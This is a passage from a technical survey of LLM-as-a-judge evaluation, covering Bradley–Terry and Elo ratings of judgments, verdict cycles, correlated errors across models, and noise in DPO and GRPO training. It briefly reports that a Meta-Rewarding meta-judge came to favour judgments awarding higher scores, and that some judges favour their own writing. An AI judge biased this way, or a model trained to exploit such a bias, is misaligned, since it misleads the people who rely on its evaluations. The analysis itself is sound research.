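When the items are language models, researchers can collect far more comparisons for each item. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026) tested how closely ratings from LLM verdicts match ratings from human votes. The researchers took 2,000 battles among 20 models from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They had an LLM, Gemma-4-31B, judge the same battles, then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to its verdicts and another to the human votes.

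The judge's ratings differed from the human ratings by 54 Elo points on average. A 54-point lead corresponds to winning about 58% of the time, so errors of this size can easily swap the ranking of two similar models but will rarely swap that of two very different ones. In a separate comparison of eight open models, the estimated ratings ranged from 357 to 1103.

Here soft outcomes helped. The judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the difference into a probability:

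$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_A - s_B)\big).$$

A score of 10 against 1 counts as 0.94 of a win, and 10 against 9 as 0.57. Rounding these values to plain wins and losses made the ratings less accurate. Qian and colleagues found that rounding improved accuracy for most of their smaller judges, so whether to round depends on how informative the judge's numbers are.

The same judge did much worse on individual battles. Lushtaku and colleagues measured its agreement with voters using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemma's kappa was 0.17, which corresponds to agreeing with the voter in about 59% of battles if each side wins half the time. Yet its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ranking (95% interval 0.36 to 0.91). Another judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a lower kappa of 0.13 and a higher correlation of 0.78, although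 the intervals overlap almost completely.

The low kappa is partly due to the voters. When the researchers labelled 200 battles themselves, their agreement with the votes was only about 0.2. People disagree about which answer is better, so no judge could predict every vote. But a question such as when the Earth is closest to the Sun has a correct answer, so when two judgments about it disagree, at least one is wrong.

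### Rating judges against planted errors

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, also rated models, but for their skill as judges. They generated pairs of conversations about the same document and planted one flaw, such as an invented answer or a contradiction of something said earlier, in one turn of one conversation in each pair. A judge had to identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. It got credit only if all three were right, so it could not earn credit for the right verdict with the wrong reason.

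In this Bradley–Terry model, each judge plays against pairs of conversations rather than against other judges. It wins against a pair if it gets everything right and loses otherwise. The fit gives a skill rating to each of the 21 judges and a difficulty rating to each of the 652 pairs. When every judge has tried every pair, ranking judges by rating gives the same order as ranking them by number of correct results, so the fit mainly adds the spacing between judges and the difficulty ratings. It also allows for missing results. When fitted to a random 10% of the data, the model's ranking still had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking.

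The ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 95% intervals between ±37 and ±80 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the widest interval because it succeeded on almost every pair, so each success adds little information about its rating. It leads second-place GPT-5.5 by 92 points, but their intervals overlap. The intervals account for the way one ambiguous pair can mislead many judges at once.

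A test with known labels can still favor some judges. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed. Some labels were also wrong or ambiguous, mostly on the pairs that were hardest according to the ratings, so the researchers removed the hardest 5%.

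### Why a good ranking of models is not enough

*JudgeArena* shows that a judge can be wrong in many individual battles and still rank models fairly well. Suppose one model is better than another on every prompt, and a judge picks the better model 58.5% of the time, independently on each prompt. Over 101 battles on different prompts, the majority of the judge's picks will be right about 96% of the time.

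A tournament of eleven judgments has 110 battles, which looks like a similar amount of evidence, but they all concern one answer. Suppose the true difference in quality between two items is $\delta$ on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the judge acts on prompt $q$ as if the difference were $\delta + b + u_q$. Here $b$ is a bias that is the same for every prompt, and $u_q$ is a mistake specific to that prompt, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\tau$. Over $Q$ prompts, the judge's average view of the difference is

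$$\delta + b + \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} u_q,$$

and the last term has a standard deviation of $\tau/\sqrt{Q}$. If $\tau = 1$, that is 0.1 over a hundred prompts, or about 17 Elo points. On one prompt it is 1, or about 174 points. More battles on the same prompt reduce the randomness of individual verdicts but leave $u_q$ as it was.

In the seasons example, suppose three of the eleven judgments catch the January error and eight miss it. That gives 24 pairs with one judgment of each kind, and 48 battles at two per pair. If the meta-judge wrongly places the Earth closest to the Sun in June, that error affects all 48. The results will be consistent, and the fit will rank the wrong judgments highest with high confidence.

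The same meta-judge could still rank judge models well. If it has learned the relevant fact for 80% of answers, a judge model that finds more errors will rank higher over thousands of answers. For the remaining 20%, the tournament may rank the wrong judgment first, and no one can identify those answers from the overall ranking of models.

Judge models also tend to differ more from each other than judgments sampled from a single model do. The judges in *RankJudge* span almost 1,200 points, while eleven samples from one judge may differ only in a sentence or two. Validating a meta-judge on different judge models therefore tests it mostly on easier comparisons.

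*CodeHOI* (2026) used stronger judges but no outside labels. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, compared pairs of computer-generated animations of hands handling objects. Reversing the order of the animations in each pair changed 12% to 20% of each judge's preferences, and any two judges agreed on only 68% to 84% of the pairs. Still, all four judges' Elo ratings ranked the model families that produced the animations in the same order.

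Scores that are often wrong for single judgments can still be useful for training, because DPO learns from thousands of questions. If 80% of the chosen judgments are better than the rejected ones and the errors in the rest have no consistent bias, the judge should still improve. The term $b$ is more dangerous because averaging over questions does not remove it. A meta-judge that prefers high scores makes the same mistake across many questions, so the judge learns that preference.

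### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared the Bradley–Terry scores of individual judgments with known correct verdicts. Silva and colleagues repeat the claim that Meta-Rewarding's position-adjusted scores represent judgment quality more accurately, but the Meta-Rewarding experiment compared the trained judge's verdicts with those of people and GPT-4, and did not test the winning judgments.

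Two other studies come close to the missing test. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a judge writes several judgments of the same answers, and a separately trained model scores each judgment on its own instead of through battles. The final verdict is a vote among the top-scoring half. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a meta-judge picks the best judgment from a pool written by different models. That experiment measures how the selection affects bias and does not score every judgment.

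The missing test could use JudgeBench. A judge would write eleven judgments for each pair of answers, and a meta-judge would compare every pair of judgments in both orders. Researchers would score the judgments from the same comparisons in three ways, by counting wins, averaging the meta-judge's stated probabilities, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model. On questions where the eleven judgments disagree, they would measure how often a correct judgment scores above an incorrect one. Scores unrelated to correctness would rank the correct judgment higher 50% of the time.

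Counting wins and fitting a Bradley–Terry model produce the same ranking when the round robin is complete and equally weighted. The researchers could therefore also delete battles at random and see which rule loses the least accuracy. They could also check whether the GRPO advantages computed from each rule are higher for correct judgments. The differences may well be small. When Ahn compared two reliability-weighted Bradley–Terry fits on the same verdicts about texts, the fits' correlations with human ratings differed by only 0.1 to 1.4 points.

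The most important baseline would be the majority verdict of the eleven judgments, which needs no meta-judge. If eight of the eleven are wrong, the majority is wrong, but a useful meta-judge would sometimes pick one of the three correct ones. JudgeBench cannot reveal a preference for high scores, but a second set of answers, each scored by human experts, would. Planted flaws like those in *RankJudge* would show whether the top-scoring judgment also gave the right reason.

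With 350 pairs of answers, the test would take 3,850 judgments and 38,500 comparisons, about 7% of the comparisons in a single round of Meta-Rewarding.

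## Stress tests: inconsistent verdicts, shared errors and small samples

Judgments can receive equal Bradley–Terry scores even when the meta-judge consistently prefers one judgment in every pair. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time in both orders, its verdicts form a contradictory cycle. Each judgment wins two of its four battles, so the scores and their standard errors are the same as if the two judgments in every pair had each won once. Equal scores give GRPO no learning signal in either case.

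### How often verdicts form cycles

If a judge compared three answers in pairs by flipping a coin each time, its verdicts would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges compare three models' answers to AlpacaEval instructions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle for 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in strength, and for 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% for every group of models, only slightly below the coin-flip rate. A tournament of judgments sampled from one judge probably resembles the case where the models are similar in strength.

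Position bias explains part of this. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of instructions included at least one comparison whose result depended on the order. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing each pair in one random order. Some cycles remained even where no comparison depended on the order. By contrast, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports almost no cycles among verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. But few groups of three had only such verdicts, and finding no cycles in 117 groups is still consistent with a true rate of about 2.5%. Xu and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles.

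Later measurements vary with the judge and the task. On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports at least one cycle among four answers on 5.0% of prompts for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Many tournaments can contain a cycle even when few groups of three form one. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups of three formed a cycle, but 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one. On one article, Mistral-Small's verdicts formed a cycle in 30.4% of the groups. A tournament of eleven judgments contains 165 groups of three, so a 2% rate would produce about three cycles.

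If every pair has one clear winner, the win totals are enough to count the cycles. A group of three without a cycle has exactly one member that beats the other two, and a judgment that beats $w_m$ others is that member in $w_m(w_m-1)/2$ groups. The number of cycles among eleven judgments is therefore

$$165 - \sum_m \frac{w_m(w_m-1)}{2}.$$

A strict ranking has totals of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0, and no cycles. If every judgment beats five others, there are 55 cycles, the most possible, and the equal scores reflect contradictory verdicts rather than ties.

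### How much a round robin helps

AlpacaEval's ranking can depend on its choice of baseline model. When Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 models as the baseline, only four kept the same rank throughout. A round robin with a Bradley–Terry fit agreed better with human votes than a single baseline did. With an adjustment for answer length, Kendall's rank correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, meaning that four more of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order as in the human ranking. The study did not compare the fit with win counts from the same round robin, so part of the gain may come from having more opponents.

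Averaging over instructions also reduced cycles. They were common on single instructions, but the researchers found none among whole models. A tournament of judgments concerns only one answer, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

Removing cycles does not reliably improve a ranking. Gupta and Kumar tried an exact method that removes all cycles by overruling as few verdicts as possible, and compared its rankings of the eight summarization systems with human rankings. The method put one more pair of systems in the human order when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, one fewer with GPT-4o-mini, and made no difference with the other two judges. For each judge, Bradley–Terry scores and win rates agreed equally well with the human rankings.

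### Predicting held-out battles

A better way to check the fit is to leave out all the battles between a given pair of judgments, fit the scores to the rest and predict the missing results. Leaving out only one of the two orders would make the test too easy, because the other order usually has the same winner.

This check can distinguish a cycle from three split pairs. If the battles between A and C are left out of the tournament with a cycle, the remaining battles put A above B and B above C. With an L2 penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 0.68, 0 and −0.68, which give A a 79% chance of beating C. But C won both battles, so the log loss is 1.58 per battle, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Leaving out either of the other two pairs gives the same loss. In the tournament where every pair split, the prediction is always 50% and the log loss is 0.69. For eleven judgments, one could divide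 the 55 pairs into five groups and predict each group from the other four.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran this kind of test on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes, and people in moral dilemmas, with 50 items per task. The researchers first checked a rule that follows from the Bradley–Terry model and from any other model with one score per item and independent noise. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than independent noise could explain, even when the prompt and the order stayed the same.

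Their alternative is a mixture, in which each verdict comes from one of several Bradley–Terry rankings chosen at random. In most cases it predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. In the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B, the most heavily weighted ranking placed Denver 41st of the 50 cities by population, while two others with a combined weight of 41% placed it third.

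Liu and colleagues, by contrast, treat cycles as random errors around one ranking. Chawla and colleagues note that they cannot separate the mixture from noise that is correlated between comparisons, so either could explain the results. If the mixture explanation is right, a meta-judge might favor accurate judgments on some runs and clearly written ones on others, and a single score would average the two standards.

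Good predictions show only that one score per judgment describes the meta-judge's preferences. The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding came to choose the judgment that awarded the higher score almost every time, so an Elo or Bradley–Terry model fitted to its verdicts would predict held-out verdicts very well wherever the awarded scores differed.

### Why more battles do not remove a bias

The battles in Meta-Rewarding could not separate a judgment's quality from the meta-judge's preference for high scores. The same problem arises with any other feature a meta-judge favors, such as length. If a judgment has true quality $q$ and an amount $f$ of the feature, and the meta-judge favors the feature with strength $b$, the fitted scores approach $q + b f$ rather than $q$ as the number of battles grows.

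In the seasons example, suppose A, which found the January error, has a quality of 1 and C has a quality of 0. If C is 200 words longer and every hundred words add 0.8, C gains 1.6 from length, which puts it 0.6 ahead of A, and it wins 65% of battles. A still has a 35% chance of coming out ahead in a single battle, but over 101 battles it would win the majority only about once in a thousand tournaments, because more battles reduce the role of luck, which sometimes let the better judgment win.

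### What repeated verdicts are worth

If each of $n$ verdicts has variance $s^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big) = \frac{s^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

The effective number $n_{\text{eff}}$ is how many independent verdicts would give an equally precise average. Ten verdicts on one pair with $\rho = 0.3$ have an effective number of $10/3.7$, or about 2.7. Adding more verdicts can't raise it above $1/0.3$, or about 3.3.

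The relevant correlation is between errors, measured over many pairs. Repeated runs of a meta-judge on the same pair are separate random draws, but they all reflect what the model gets wrong about that pair. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the random and shared errors separately, using 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers by the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 across questions. Once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question, almost no correlation remained.

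Thirty answers from one model were therefore about as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, but would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if the model had been unbiased on every question. Discussion between copies of a model brought their answers 93% closer together but left the shared error unchanged. These figures are for numerical estimates, so verdicts may be less correlated.

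Repeating a comparison makes the verdict more stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. The majority verdict from eleven runs matched the majority from all 50 about 95% of the time. The study has only 29 pairs and does not test whether the majority was right.

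Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, did test this, on multiple-choice science questions that models answered 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but GPT-4.1's answers agreed more often.

### Panels of different models

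A panel of different models should have less correlated errors, but the gain is limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on the answer pairs in RewardBench. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online products, and *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations among 13 judges on three sets of rated answers. The table applies the formula above to the average correlations from these studies.

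| Panel | Mean correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, 9 judges, RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL*, 13 judges, HelpSteer 2 and 3 | 0.49 | 1.9 |
| *RoPoLL*, 13 judges, UltraFeedback | 0.71 | 1.4 |

Kohli's panel was right 92.7% of the time on RewardBench, and its best member 95.5%. On the sentence pairs, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators; if the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have. Weighting the models by accuracy barely helped, even when the correct labels were used to set the weights. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat every individual judge. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new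 prompt.

Different models often make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge. LLM judges gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected from how often they gave that grade elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Stronger models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors.

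### Self-preference

Some models also favor their own writing. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten models answer 500 questions and then judge every pair of answers. It compared the Elo rating each model gave itself with the average rating it received from the other nine. GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% above that average, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% below it.

The researchers then trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings toward the average of all ten. On a separate set of questions, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They acknowledge that the method would preserve, and might strengthen, a bias that most of the judges share.

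Self-preference matters less when one model writes all the judgments, as in Meta-Rewarding. If the meta-judge favors its own writing equally in every judgment, $b f$ is the same for all of them and cancels out. Self-preference becomes a problem when judgments from several models are compared, or when some samples sound more like the meta-judge's typical writing than others.

### Why the top score is usually too high

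Selecting the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor a judgment whose score is too high by chance. For eleven equally good judgments with two independent battles per pair, the standard error of 0.60 for a difference between two scores corresponds to a standard error of 0.43 for each score. The largest of eleven draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore about $1.59 \times 0.43 = 0.68$ above the mean, as if that judgment beat an average one 66% of the time. If both orders of a pair always give the same result, the average top score rises to 0.96.

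The top judgment is still overrated when the judgments' true scores differ. If those true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.43, the top fitted score averages 0.96, but that judgment's true score averages 0.48. An L2 penalty with $\lambda = 5.5$, which matches this spread of true scores, would roughly halve all the fitted scores and remove the overrating on average.

### How few battles can change a ranking

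Early work on ranking language models used online Elo, whose ratings also depend on the order of matches. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models and shuffled the results. When the better model won at least 60% of matches, the ranking was stable. When it won only slightly more than half, a single order could put the weaker model ahead, especially with large rating updates. Averaging over at least 100 orders made the ratings stable.

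Small updates caused a different error. In one simulation, model A usually beat B, B won 51% of its matches against C, and A and C never played each other. With the smallest updates, C finished above B even after averaging over 100 match orders. B had lost many points to A, and the updates were too small to fully account for A's strength.

Close competitors are hard to rank with a Bradley–Terry fit, even after many matches. If one model has a 51% chance of winning each match against another, the weaker model will win most of 1,000 matches about a quarter of the time.

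Even on large leaderboards, rankings can depend on a few battles. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each battle influenced the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the scores. The table shows how many removals were enough to change which model ranked first.

| Data | Battles removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
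| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM verdicts | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench, LLM verdicts | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two human votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly influence the fit, as they do online Elo ratings. These are worst cases found by a search, so removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader.

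In a tournament of eleven judgments, chance alone can easily change which one finishes first. If the judgments are equally good, the leader finishes on average only slightly more than one win ahead of the runner-up. Reversing one of the leader's wins over the runner-up changes that gap by two wins. At the average rate of inconsistency that Yagubyan measured, about 15 of the 110 verdicts would differ from the meta-judge's usual one. He deliberately used closely matched pairs, and sampled judgments also tend to be closely matched.

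### Noise that training can tolerate

A fragile ranking may still be good enough for training. If first and second place swap because the two judgments are almost equally good, training with DPO suffers little whichever is chosen. In the example where true differences and noise have the same spread, the chosen judgment has an average true score of 0.48 and the rejected one −0.48. The chosen judgment is better in about 98% of pairs, although its true lead is on average only half its measured lead.

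Independent noise also averages out over thousands of questions, so it mainly slows training, whereas a consistent preference for length trains the judge to write longer judgments.

Some training results fit this argument. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on Elo ratings computed from Qwen3-32B's verdicts. Qwen3-14B's Arena-Hard score rose from 49.1 to 52.0, even though verdicts like these contain cycles. When the researchers discarded verdicts that conflicted with an overall ranking and rewarded each answer's remaining wins minus losses, the score was 52.9. Each trained score has an uncertainty of about ±1.1, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The second method had a clearer advantage on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, where it scored 8.56, compared with 8.32 for Elo ratings and 7.95 before training. Discarding conflicting verdicts may therefore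 help, but the model also improved without it.

Random rewards also barely changed the share of issues fixed in the software-repair experiment by Wu and colleagues, but those rewards were small by design, and the model learned from the tests as well.

Neither experiment varied the amount of noise while keeping everything else fixed. Researchers could test the argument directly by training two judges on the same set of judgment tournaments. For the first judge, they would reverse 20% of the verdicts at random. For the second, they would reverse the same number, but only verdicts in which the shorter judgment had won. If the argument is right, the first judge should still improve, but more slowly, while the second should learn to write longer judgments.
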